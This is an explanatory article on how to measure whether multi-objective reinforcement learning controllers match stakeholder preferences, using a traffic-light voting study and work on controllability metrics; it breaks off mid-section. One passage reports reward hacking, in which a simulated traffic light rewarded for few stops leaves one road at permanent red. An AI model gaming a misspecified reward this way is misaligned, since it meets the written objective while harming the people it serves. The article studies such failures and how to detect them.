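# Measuring how well a multi-objective reinforcement learning controller matches stakeholder preferences

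## What was left unmeasured when a traffic light was trained to follow drivers' votes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward later. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the program receives a separate reward for each quantity its designers care about. These quantities, called objectives, often conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam. Farmers downstream want the lake to fill over winter so that they can irrigate in summer, while people on the shore want it low enough not to flood them.

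A controller is a learned system whose actions affect other people, and its stakeholders are the people or groups whose preferences should count. Engineers usually judge by eye, calling a controller aligned with its stakeholders when its simulated results look balanced. Measuring alignment requires a number, defined in advance, that relates what the controller does to what particular people want, and a way to determine that number. A small traffic-light experiment from 2023 shows how different judging alignment by eye can be from measuring it.

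### The intersection and the vocabulary

Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, built a controller for a simulated crossing of two one-way roads. The controller observes the state, which is how full each incoming road is in each of three equal segments. Every five seconds it chooses one of two actions, green for North–South or green for West–East. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. After each decision it is scored by two reward functions, one per objective. The first is minus the number of stops cars made since the last decision, and the second is minus the time cars spent standing, so fewer stops and less standing time give higher rewards.

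A decision that pays off now may cost something later, so reinforcement learning judges a policy by its return, the discounted sum of all the rewards in a run:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, delaying a reward by ten steps reduces its weight to about a third. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the controller takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

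With two objectives, the reward, return and value are each a pair of numbers. In Hayes and colleagues' definition, this is the only formal difference between a multi-objective decision process and an ordinary one. Pairs often can't rank two policies the way single numbers can, because one policy may have fewer stops and the other shorter waits. One policy clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The return vectors that no other policy beats in this sense form the Pareto front. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the front can be extremely large, so most methods aim for a good approximation of it.

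To choose a point on the front, somebody has to supply preferences. The simplest form is a list of preference weights, non-negative numbers that sum to one and express how much each objective matters to a stakeholder. Multiplying each entry of the value vector by its weight and adding up gives a utility, a single number for how good the result is for that person:

$$u = w_{\text{stops}} V_{\text{stops}} + w_{\text{waits}} V_{\text{waits}}$$

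People weight objectives differently, so the same policy has a different utility for each of them. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe systems in which each stakeholder has a personal utility function over shared objectives. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) proposes keeping several learned policies available and switching between them as users' preferences change.

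Utility need not be a weighted sum. Someone might care only about whichever objective is doing worst, and then it matters whether utility is computed before or after averaging over runs. Suppose half of all runs end with returns of (4, 0) and the other half with (0, 4). The average return is (2, 2), and its worse entry is 2, but the worse entry in every run is 0. Hayes and colleagues recommend computing utility from the average return when a person lives with the average over many runs, and computing it for each run when a single outcome is what counts, as for a patient in medical treatment. For a weighted sum the two calculations agree. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out a practical drawback of the per-run calculation in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. Under a non-linear utility the best action generally depends on the rewards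 so far, so the controller needs a reward signal, or a stand-in for one, even after it has stopped learning. For a traffic light that would mean equipment in the street to count stops and time waits.

### From votes to a green light

The 2023 design responds to a failure that Korecki and colleagues call reward hacking, in which a controller achieves the reward its designers wrote down but produces a result they did not want. For example, a city that wants lower emissions might reward the light for few stops, since cars emit most when they pull away from a standstill. The light can then do very well by giving West–East permanent green. Cars on that road never stop, and cars on the other road stop only once because they never get to move again. Korecki and colleagues reproduced this outcome in their simulation.

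The paper proposes letting drivers vote. A driver stuck at a red light might care about emissions at first and waiting time later, and a controller that followed the votes could respond to that change.

The controller has two neural networks of a type called a deep Q-network, which takes in a state and puts out a Q-value for each action. One learns only from the stops reward, the other only from the waits reward. When a decision is due, each network produces two Q-values, and a function called softmax turns each pair into positive numbers that sum to one:

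$$q_1 = \frac{e^{Q_1}}{e^{Q_1}+e^{Q_2}}, \qquad q_2 = \frac{e^{Q_2}}{e^{Q_1}+e^{Q_2}}$$

Both numbers are near 0.5 when a network's ratings for the two actions are about the same, and they approach 1 and 0 when one rating is far above the other.

Then only the drivers on the incoming lanes vote. Each chooses whether the light should pursue fewer stops or shorter waits for all traffic, not just for their own car. Under majority voting, the winning objective gets a weight of 1 and the other gets 0. Under proportional voting, each objective's weight is its share of the votes. For each action, the controller multiplies the two softmax numbers by these weights and adds the results. It then takes the action with the higher total.

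In a made-up example, the stops network puts 0.55 on West–East and 0.45 on North–South, a mild preference. The waits network puts 0.10 on West–East and 0.90 on North–South, because a long queue has built up there. Seven drivers in ten vote for fewer stops. Under majority voting, only the stops network counts, and West–East keeps its green light. Under proportional voting, West–East totals 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.415, North–South totals 0.585, and the light changes. The minority prevails because it has far more at stake in this decision. The authors intended this, because the weighted sum tends to avoid actions that are very bad for one objective.

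However, it relies on a comparison that softmax cannot fully provide. Softmax depends on the difference between two Q-values, and that difference depends on the unit of the reward. The 0.10 and 0.90 above correspond to a gap of about 2.2 between the waits network's Q-values. If those are in seconds, recording waits in minutes would shrink the gap to 0.037 and give softmax values of roughly 0.49 and 0.51. West–East would then total 0.53 and keep its green light, even though the traffic and votes are the same.

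A second complication is that each network's Q-values predict what happens if that network alone chooses every later action. In the combined controller, both networks influence every decision. The weighted total is therefore a workable way to choose an action, but it doesn't predict how well the combined controller will serve the people who voted.

### The experiment

Korecki and colleagues ran the controller in CityFlow, a traffic simulator, on roads where cars leaving at one end came back at the other. They tested six levels of demand, with 11 and 6, 11 and 11, 22 and 11, 22 and 22, 32 and 16, and 32 and 32 cars on the North–South and West–East roads respectively. They ran each level 100 times from different random starting points, and each run lasted 3,600 steps, representing an hour of traffic. Half the drivers always voted for fewer stops and half for shorter waits, though the mix among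 the cars approaching the light varied from moment to moment.

When the stops network controlled the light alone, it never switched it, which kept stops close to zero at every demand level but left one road waiting forever. With the waits network alone, the light in effect alternated constantly, so waits were close to zero but stops were frequent. The two voting controllers never matched either network on its own objective, but they did reasonably well on both objectives. Proportional voting beat majority voting at four of the six demand levels and tied with it at medium balanced demand. At the highest level, it had fewer stops but longer waits. Average speed hardly depended on the method.

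Korecki and colleagues also tried a single network with one combined reward. One version rescaled stops and waits, then added them with equal weights. That network fell back into the bad solution, with almost no stops and very long waits. Korecki and colleagues take this as a sign of how easily one can misspecify weights, and that may be right. Hayes and colleagues caution more generally that the relation between reward weights and outcomes can be non-linear, so equal weights need not lead to equal results. But for somebody who weighs the two rescaled quantities equally, permanent green might be the best policy. The results do not show which reading is correct, because nobody had written down what the drivers' utility was.

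Another single network used a Cobb–Douglas reward, a formula from economics that multiplies the two quantities instead of adding them. At both low demand levels, it had fewer stops and shorter waits than the proportional voting controller, even though it did not count votes. Results were mixed at medium demand. At high demand, the voting controller did better, matching the better of the two single networks on each objective.

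### The evidence for alignment

Korecki and colleagues conclude that their method aligns well with both preferences in the population. They support this with two kinds of evidence.

The first is a set of radar plots. Each has three axes, for stops, waits and speed, and each controller appears as a triangle whose corners lie further out where it does better. The authors suggest reading a larger triangle as better overall performance. For three evenly spaced axes with lengths a, b and c, the area is

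$$\frac{\sqrt{3}}{4}\,(ab + bc + ca)$$

Because the lengths are multiplied together, this formula favours controllers that are middling on everything over those that are excellent on one thing. Drivers may favour them too, but the area is calculated without votes or preference weights, so it would be the same if nine in ten drivers had wanted fewer stops. The experiment tested only a half-and-half split, which the authors list as a limitation. With that split, it is hard to distinguish a result that follows the votes from one that is simply balanced.

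The second kind of evidence does concern decisions. The authors computed correlations between the actions that the stops network, the waits network and the voting controller would each choose in a given state. The stops and waits networks' choices correlated weakly, as one would expect from networks with opposing objectives. The voting controller's choices correlated with the stops network's at some demand levels and with the waits network's at others.

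This is closer to what a measure of alignment should capture, but it is weak evidence because it counts every state equally. A controller that decides every five seconds makes 720 decisions an hour. Two controllers could each depart from the drivers' preferred action in 36 of those decisions, so that both agree with the drivers 95 per cent of the time. One might depart only when the roads are nearly empty, and nobody would notice. The other might make all 36 departures in a row, holding a full queue at red for three extra minutes.

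Researchers working on robots and games have run into the same problem. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, argue that for many tasks the choice of action hardly matters in most states but matters a great deal in a few. A car alone on a highway can speed up or drift slightly without consequence, but if a car in front brakes hard, only one response will do. They call a state critical when the best action's Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses a related formula, the highest Q-value minus the lowest, to summarise what a policy does. At an intersection with two actions, the formulas differ only by a factor of two.

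One could weight each agreement by how much the state matters. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, did something like this to compare two game-playing or driving agents. Their algorithm follows one agent and, wherever the other would act differently, lets the other act for a few steps. It then compares the values of the states the two agents reach. Some disagreements have almost no effect, such as whether to overtake on the left or on the right. But they warn that different agents' Q-values may not share a scale, and at the intersection one must also choose whose Q-values to use. By the stops network's Q-values, a queue that has been standing for ten minutes is not critical, since standing cars make no new stops. Weighting states by how much they matter therefore requires already knowing what the stakeholders care about.

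Evidence from self-driving cars suggests the problem is more than theoretical. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained models to imitate an expert driver in simulation and measured how closely each one's steering matched the expert's. Models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they then drove. This is partly because the pattern of errors over time matters. Small random errors make a car wobble around the right path, while a steady error in one direction ends in a crash. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) similarly found that errors in the resulting path tracked driving success better than errors in single steering or acceleration commands. A traffic light has no expert demonstrations to copy, but queues build up over its successive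 decisions much as steering errors do.

Korecki and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their discussion of limitations that "a more formal quantification of the alignment of our approach would be valuable."

Later work on traffic signals uses more informative measures but leaves much the same gap. Adam and Schmidtner (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, trained controllers that let an operator adjust bus priority while the light is running, without retraining. At one New York intersection, raising the bus weight from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the average bus delay from 16.6 to 11.3 seconds and raised the delay of other vehicles from 10.1 to 12.3 seconds. The evaluation covers 13 intersections and includes the delay of the worst-off tenth of other vehicles, as well as hypervolume, a standard score for the range and quality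 of the available trade-offs. But the operator sets the bus weight, and Adam and Schmidtner did not measure what weight bus passengers or car drivers would choose.

### An invented intersection

A small example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows the inputs to a formal measure. A traffic light at an intersection has three available policies: never switch, switch constantly, or do something in between. Each policy has one score for few stops and another for short waits. These scores are the policy's average returns, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 is the best. Of the two groups of drivers, Group 1 cares mostly about stops and has preference weights of (0.8, 0.2) for stops and waits, while Group 2 cares mostly about waits and has weights of (0.2, 0.8).

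| Policy (invented) | Few stops | Short waits | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Switch constantly | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The mixed policy's utility for group 1, for example, is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62. None of the three policies beats another on both objectives, so all three are on the Pareto front, and the front alone isn't enough to choose between them.

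The mixed policy is neither group's favourite. It is the best of the three only for a driver whose weight on stops lies between about 0.33 and 0.64. An even split in the population does not mean that each driver wants an equal balance of the two objectives. If the votes in the 2023 experiment are taken literally, every driver had weights of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and with the scores in the table each would prefer one of the extreme policies to the mixed one. The voting controller may well be a good compromise among such drivers, but calling it aligned with both preferences requires a rule for what counts as a good compromise, and that rule has to be part of the measure.

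### Three tasks in the word "formal"

A more formal quantification could mean any of three different pieces of work, and success at one does not bring the others with it.

One task is to define alignment by writing a function that takes a policy, an environment and the stakeholders' preferences and returns a number. For the invented intersection, one such definition is the average utility of the two groups, which gives the mixed policy 0.65 and each extreme policy 0.50. Another is the utility of the worse-off group, which gives 0.62 and 0.20 respectively. Both definitions are precise, but which one is right depends on what the drivers owe each other, and more simulation will not settle that.

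Another is to estimate the number for a particular controller. The mixed policy's score of 0.6 on stops comes from an invented table; in practice, somebody has to run the policy and count the stops. If group 1's utility varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a hundred independent runs give its average to within about 0.02 either way, at 95 per cent confidence. That margin covers chance variation between runs of the same kind, but not a demand level that nobody simulated or a mistake in group 1's weights.

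The last approach is to prove a bound. From an explicit model of the intersection, one might prove that no car waits longer than two minutes, whatever the pattern of arrivals, or derive a certificate, which guarantees that group 1's utility stays above some floor with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. Korecki and colleagues had 100 runs per demand level, enough for decent estimates of average stops and waits, but without a definition of alignment they had nothing further to estimate or bound. A proof also doesn't make up for a poor definition. For example, under the policy that never switches, one can prove without running any simulations that no car on the West–East road will ever meet a red light.

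## Why can a controller that ignores preferences score well on the usual measures?

Most published scores for multi-objective controllers measure the range of trade-offs a controller can produce, not whether each stakeholder gets the trade-off that suits them. This matters most for preference-conditioned controllers, such as Adam and Schmidtner's for bus priority, in which a single learned policy takes preference weights as an input alongside the state. If the policy ignores the weights or responds to them in reverse, its scores may not show it.

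### Four common measures

Researchers evaluate a preference-conditioned controller by running it with many weight vectors and recording the return vector each one produces. Hypervolume, sparsity and the expected utility metric depend only on the set of these return vectors, written F below, and not on which weights produced which returns.

Hypervolume is the most widely reported. Zitzler and Thiele introduced it in 1998 to compare evolutionary algorithms, which produce a whole population of solutions instead of one. It is the volume of the region between the solutions and a reference point r that is worse than all of them:

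$$HV(F; r) = \text{Vol}\Big(\bigcup_{v \in F} \{z : r \le z \le v\}\Big)$$

With two objectives, each return vector and r mark opposite corners of a rectangle. Hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that a set of solutions that completely dominates another always has the larger hypervolume, a useful property that many other measures lack.

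But hypervolume can also grow because of gains on one objective alone, as Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras (2022), in *PD-MORL*, note. Researchers therefore often report sparsity next to it, to show whether the solutions fill the front densely or leave large gaps. For N solutions, one sorts the values on each objective d and averages the squared gaps between neighbours:

$$Sp(F) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{d} \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \big(v^d_{(i)} - v^d_{(i+1)}\big)^2$$

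A low value counts as good, because a dense front gives users a finer choice.

Neither formula contains any preference weights. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, argued that comparisons between algorithms should rest on utility for the user. Since designers may not know a user's utility function in advance, they proposed averaging over many possible ones. (They also proposed a companion measure for the largest loss of utility, a form of regret.) When utility is a weighted sum, their expected utility metric takes the form given in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023):

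$$EUM(F) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{v \in F} \; w \cdot v\Big]$$

The term w · v is the weighted sum of the returns. For each weight vector, the formula selects the solution in F that is best for someone with those weights, then averages the resulting utilities. Hayes and colleagues caution that this average means little without a good prior, which is a realistic guess at how common each set of weights is among users.

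Cosine similarity does use the pairing of weights and returns. It is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction:

$$\cos(w, v) = \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Basaklar and colleagues introduced the cosine similarity between the user's weights and an action's Q-values as an aid to training, because a weighted sum can mislead when objectives have different scales. In their example, one objective runs from 0 to 1, another runs from 1 to 10, and the user gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. One action has Q-values of (0.9, 1) and another has (0.1, 10). The weighted sums are 0.91 and 1.09, so the controller picks the second action, which does badly on the objective the user cares about more. Multiplying each sum by its cosine similarity gives about 0.68 and 0.13, which reverses the choice. Other researchers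 later used cosine similarity to evaluate finished controllers.

### Three controllers for one intersection

At the invented intersection from the previous section, never switching scored (1, 0) on stops and waits, constant switching scored (0, 1), and the mixed policy scored (0.6, 0.7). Group 1 weighted stops and waits (0.8, 0.2), and group 2 weighted them (0.2, 0.8).

Suppose a preference-conditioned controller never switches the light when it receives group 1's weights and switches it constantly when it receives group 2's, so each group gets its favourite policy. A second controller is the same except that its input is reversed, so group 1 gets constant switching and group 2 gets a light that never changes. A third controller ignores its input and runs the mixed policy for everyone.

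| Measure (invented example) | Correct wiring | Reversed wiring | Ignores weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, r = (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | undefined |
| Expected utility metric | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Average utility the groups receive | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

Reversing the wires leaves F unchanged because the controller still produces the same two return vectors. Hypervolume, sparsity and the expected utility metric therefore stay the same, but each group's utility falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

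The utility-based metric misses this because its formula takes a maximum, which credits each group with the best solution in F whether or not the controller would run that solution for them. This makes sense when somebody picks the best policy for each user from a set of separate policies, and Zintgraf and colleagues were writing about solution sets of that kind. With a preference-conditioned controller, the learned policy determines which solution each group gets, and it may not be the best one for them.

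Some researchers use the name "expected utility" for a different formula, which replaces the maximum with the return that the controller actually achieves under each weight vector:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\,w \cdot v_w\,\big]$$

*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) and *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) define expected utility this way. At the intersection, it equals the average utility in the fourth row of the table, so it does reveal the reversed wiring. A reader who finds a high expected utility in a paper has to check which formula the paper used.

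The controller that ignores weights has by far the highest hypervolume, because a solution in the middle covers a large rectangle while the extreme solutions cover long, thin ones. Placing the reference point r at (−1, −1) reverses the ranking without any change in the traffic. The two controllers that use extreme policies then score 3.00, and the one that ignores weights scores 2.72.

Cosine similarity drops sharply when the weights are swapped, but it is still 0.85 for the controller that ignores them. Weights and rescaled scores are never negative, so the angle between them is at most 90 degrees. With two objectives, equal scores are within 45 degrees of any user's weights, which gives a cosine of at least 0.71. The measure doesn't show the direction of an error. For a driver who weights stops and waits equally, never switching and constant switching both give 0.71. Cosine similarity also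 ignores the size of the returns: scores of (0.08, 0.02) would give group 1 a cosine of 1 but a utility of only 0.068.

### How training can produce such a controller

Ordinary training can leave a controller partly insensitive to its preference weights. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the problem to conflict between objectives during learning. On standard robot-control benchmarks, the adjustments for different objectives conflicted in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps. The paper's proposed remedy includes a penalty for behaving the same way under different weights.

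Bonin and colleagues found another cause in a technique for reusing data. After a run, the training program relabels the experience as if the trade-off the controller achieved were the one requested. For example, a simulated hopping robot might be told to balance speed against energy use and fall over after a few dozen steps. Relabelling then trains it as if its brief forward shuffle were what the user wanted. Over many runs, the learned values cover an ever narrower range of preferences, and the robot ends up serving every user with behaviour suited to a small part of the range. The technique made results worse in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and environment they tested, and better in one.

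To measure the damage, they counted abandoned preferences, meaning weight vectors for which utility falls below 90 per cent of what the same algorithm achieves without relabelling. Blending the achieved trade-off with the requested weights, in a ratio of one to three, cut the share of abandoned preferences from 69 to 6 per cent. The count detects collapse well, but it too depends only on the set of achieved returns, so a controller that matches preferences to the wrong trade-offs would pass.

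### Controllability

De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring the missing property directly. They call it controllability, the degree to which changes in the preference weights produce the intended changes in behaviour. Their definition starts from the mapping that takes each weight vector w to the returns v_w that the controller achieves when it receives w. A function f^d rates this mapping for objective d, and controllability is the average rating over all weight vectors:

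$$CO^d = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\,f^d(w, v_w)\,\big]$$

Adding the values for all objectives gives a total. The definition is a template because the result depends on the choice of f^d. That choice is meant to capture whether returns depend on the weights in an orderly way and whether different weights produce measurably different returns.

For preference weights, they recommend Spearman's rank correlation. One runs the controller with n weight vectors and, for each objective d, ranks the runs twice: by the weight on that objective (W^d) and by the return achieved on it (V^d). The coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks:

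$$\rho^d = \frac{\text{cov}\big(R(W^d), R(V^d)\big)}{\sigma_{R(W^d)} \; \sigma_{R(V^d)}}$$

The coefficient is 1 when more weight on an objective always comes with a higher return on that objective, −1 when the order is reversed, and around 0 when the two are unrelated. At the intersection, the correct wiring gives +1 for both stops and waits, and the reversed wiring gives −1 for both. The coefficient is undefined for the controller that ignores weights, because its returns are all the same and can't be ranked.

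With only two weight vectors, the rank correlation can only be +1 or −1 unless there is a tie, so a real test needs many more. It also requires choosing how to count mistakes. Kendall's rank correlation, an alternative that de las Heras Molins and colleagues mention, depends only on how many pairs of runs are in the right order, whereas Spearman's gives extra weight to runs that are far out of place. If five runs are in perfect order except that the first and last are swapped, Spearman's coefficient is −0.6 and Kendall's is −0.4.

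### The test on three games

De las Heras Molins and colleagues then tested whether the usual measures can distinguish a controllable agent from one that cannot see preferences. They used three video games with three objectives each. In Tetris, the agent earns separate rewards for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In Snake, 256 snakes share a grid, and each earns one reward for eating food, another for eating the remains of other snakes, and a penalty for dying. The third game is a simplified multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), where two teams of five fight over a base. Its objectives are to avoid dying, gain experience points and destroy enemy towers.

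One agent learned from separate rewards and received the preference weights as an input. A second learned from the same rewards but never saw the weights, and a third learned from a single combined reward. The researchers trained each type of agent on each game with 30 random seeds and kept the best runs, judged by game performance and by the return under equal weights. They then evaluated the agents on 30 batches of games, using 30 evenly spaced weight vectors and giving the first agent a different one for each batch.

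| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity (thousandths) | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Sees weights | 0.37 | 7.2 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| MOBA | Separate rewards, no weights | 0.34 | 0.6 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| MOBA | Single reward | 1.33 | 0.4 | 2.31 | 0.79 |
| Snake | Sees weights | 1.02 | 8.8 | 1.97 | 0.78 |
| Snake | Separate rewards, no weights | 0.31 | 0.4 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
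| Snake | Single reward | 1.17 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.78 |
| Tetris | Sees weights | 0.43 | 23.4 | 5.82 | 0.72 |
| Tetris | Separate rewards, no weights | 0.12 | 0.0 | 5.71 | 0.65 |
| Tetris | Single reward | 0.13 | 0.1 | 5.68 | 0.65 |

Hypervolume and expected utility rank the single-reward agent first in MOBA and Snake, although nobody can steer it. Cosine similarity ranks the steerable agent slightly ahead in MOBA and Tetris and is tied in Snake. Sparsity ranks the steerable agent worst of the three in every game, because lower values count as better and an agent that always does the same thing has solutions that are close together.

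The rank correlations for the steerable agent are more informative. In Tetris they are 0.874 for clearing several lines, 0.733 for dropping pieces and 0.695 for rotating them, so all three controls work. In MOBA, the agent responds to the weights on survival (0.520) and experience (0.737) but hardly at all to the weight on towers (0.056). In Snake, the correlation is 0.959 for avoiding death, −0.160 for food and −0.655 for eating remains. A user who raises the weight on eating remains will therefore usually get a snake that eats fewer of them, a problem that can't be detected from any of the other four measures.

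The experiment shows that the usual measures can fail to detect controllability. It is weaker evidence of how controllable such agents typically are, because keeping only the best runs hides the variation between training runs.

### What rank correlation leaves out

The MOBA results also show why controllability cannot replace the other measures. The researchers rescaled returns to run from 0 to 1 and set the reference point 0.1 below the worst values, so with three objectives the highest possible hypervolume is about 1.1³ = 1.331. The single-reward agent reached 1.3302, so it must have come near the best observed return on all three objectives at once. Almost any user, whatever their weights, would be better off with this agent than with the one that adjusts to those weights.

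Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Suppose a controller gives group 1 scores of (0.02, 0.01) on the two objectives and group 2 scores of (0.01, 0.02). Its rank correlation is +1 for both objectives, but each group has a utility of 0.018, and both would much prefer the controller that ignores weights.

Milder versions of the same problem occur in real systems. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to trade humour against helpfulness according to weights in the prompt. It compared this model with an older method that blends the parameters of separately trained models, using the same set of weights for both. Kendall's rank correlation was a perfect 1.00 for each, but the hypervolume was 14.2 for the new model and 6.1 for the older method.

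A controller can serve stakeholders well and still show a low or even negative correlation between their weights and their returns, because pursuing one objective can also raise the return on another. Suppose the traffic light has a third objective, low emissions, which mostly goes along with few stops. Suppose also that never switching scores 1 for stops, 0 for waits and 0.8 for emissions, while constant switching scores 0, 1 and 0.2. A driver with weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is better off with never switching, by 0.78 to 0.22. A driver with weights of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) is better off with constant switching, by 0.66 to 0.34. If the controller gives each driver the better option, the second driver gets the worse result on emissions despite caring three times as much about them, so the rank correlation for that objective is −1.

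This happens because the drivers also differ in how they weigh stops against waits. Raising one weight at a time while keeping the others in fixed proportion avoids the problem. Utility is then α·v + (1 − α)·z, where α is the weight being raised, v is the return on its objective and z is the fixed mix of the other returns. A controller that always picks the best policy would accept a lower v only in exchange for a higher z. As α grows, v counts for more and z for less, so an exchange that didn't raise utility at a smaller α can't raise it at a larger one, and v therefore never falls.

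Spreading weights uniformly over all possibilities amounts to running many of these sweeps, one for each proportion of the other weights. By-products alone therefore probably don't explain the −0.655 in Snake, where the weight vectors were evenly spaced. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the reward design, and they list the training process and structural limits of the environment as other possible causes of low correlations in general. The argument about sweeps also depends on the controller acting alone, whereas how much a snake eats depends on what the other 255 snakes do.

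### What other measures assume about the weights

Rank correlation rests on the assumption that more weight on an objective should bring a higher return on it. Other recent measures rest on the same assumption or on stronger ones.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an ordering score with the same property in *GraphAllocBench*, a benchmark that simulates a city dividing resources among competing demands. To compute the score, they raise the weight on one objective from 0 to 1 in steps, draw the other weights at random, and calculate Spearman's correlation between the raised weight and the return. They rescale the correlation to run from 0 to 1, so that 0.5 means no relation, and average it over objectives and repetitions.

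On the largest problems, with 100 types of demand, the network with the higher hypervolume had the lower ordering score. On one problem, replacing a plain neural network with one designed for graphs raised hypervolume from 7.9 million to 33.7 million. Judged by hypervolume alone, this would look like a fourfold improvement, but the ordering score fell from 0.82 to 0.54, not far from what random responses would give.

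Averaging over objectives can hide how an agent responds to each preference weight, though. The Snake agent follows one weight very closely and responds to another in reverse, but its three correlations average 0.048. That rescales to 0.52, which would suggest that the agent doesn't respond to preferences.

Huang, Chen and colleagues also measured the size of the response. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk in a style set by five weights, for energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They raised each weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in equal steps, kept the others in fixed proportion to one another, and calculated the average slope of each objective's return. The slope for the objective whose weight is rising measures how strongly the robot responds. The absolute slopes for the other objectives measure spillover, which is how much the change affects them. The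 researchers divided the average response by the average spillover and called the ratio selectivity.

The results depended on the stage of training at which the separate rewards were merged. Merging them at the start gave an average response of 0.454 and a selectivity of 1.61. Merging them later, after estimating how each action affects each objective, roughly halved the response to 0.232 but raised selectivity to 2.16. The averages again hid differences between the weights. With later merging, pairs of runs were in the right order 81 per cent of the time on average but only 53 per cent for smoothness, which is close to chance, and the slope for smoothness was only 0.009.

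Selectivity also assumes that a good controller leaves the other objectives unchanged, which is often impossible when objectives conflict. At the invented intersection, the correctly wired controller gains as much on one objective as it loses on the other, so its selectivity is only 1, even though it serves both groups as well as the available policies allow.

Huang, Chen and colleagues also use hypervolume to check that their robots respond to preferences. They reason that a robot that ignores its weights would score about 0.5 on each of the five objectives, for a hypervolume of about 0.5⁵, or 0.03, well below the 0.10 to 0.32 they measured. But the check works only if such a robot gets mediocre scores. If the objectives allowed it to score 0.8 on all five, its hypervolume would be 0.33 even though it ignored its weights.

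Cosine similarity involves the stronger assumption that returns should be in the same proportions as the weights. In *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a policy to keep its behaviour within a "preference region" of the Pareto front that matches the user's weights. They found significantly better control than with earlier methods on tasks with up to six objectives. According to de las Heras Molins and colleagues, the evaluation uses cosine similarity. But a Pareto front need not contain a solution in the direction of every weight vector. Basaklar and colleagues acknowledge this and adjust the weights to the shape of the front before comparing directions.

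He and colleagues go further and want the returns to equal the weights. While training their language model, they penalise the mean squared error between the vector of average rewards and the vector of preference weights whenever it exceeds a threshold:

$$\text{MSE}(v, w) = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} (v^d - w^d)^2$$

With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the target helpfulness reward is then 0.8, and a higher reward counts as an error. They accept this, arguing that higher rewards are not always better when the aim is control. At the intersection, a policy scoring (0.8, 0.2) would have an error of zero for group 1, while a policy scoring (0.9, 0.4) would have an error of 0.025, even though it is better on both objectives. Their training also rewards a high weighted sum, which counteracts this penalty but does not remove it from the measure.

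These measures disagree partly because a weight can mean either an exchange rate or a target. As an exchange rate, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 mean that a unit of one objective is worth four units of the other. As a target, they mean that the person wants results in a ratio of four to one. He and colleagues illustrate the target reading with a simulated fisherman who can either fish or gather wood. Agents trained on the weighted sum often concentrated on one activity, which He and colleagues count as a failure to follow the weights. Yang and colleagues similarly object, in their paper's summary, that a weighted sum does not guarantee the desired trade-off. But spending all day on wood may be exactly right if the fisherman sells both goods and wood fetches four times the price of fish. If he instead needs a fire and a meal for himself, he would have no food.

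## How can alignment be defined as a number computed from behaviour?

Another way to measure alignment is to score each change from one state to the next by how much it promotes something people value, then average these scores over everything the controller does. Preference weights are needed only when there are several values to combine.

### Scoring one step at a time

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) defines a value as a preference over states of the world. For a given person and value, each transition from a state s to the next state s′ gets a number between −1 and 1, which is positive if the person prefers s′, negative if they prefer s, and 0 if they are indifferent. Someone who values short waits might give 0.5 to a step in which a queue clears and −0.5 to a step in which one forms.

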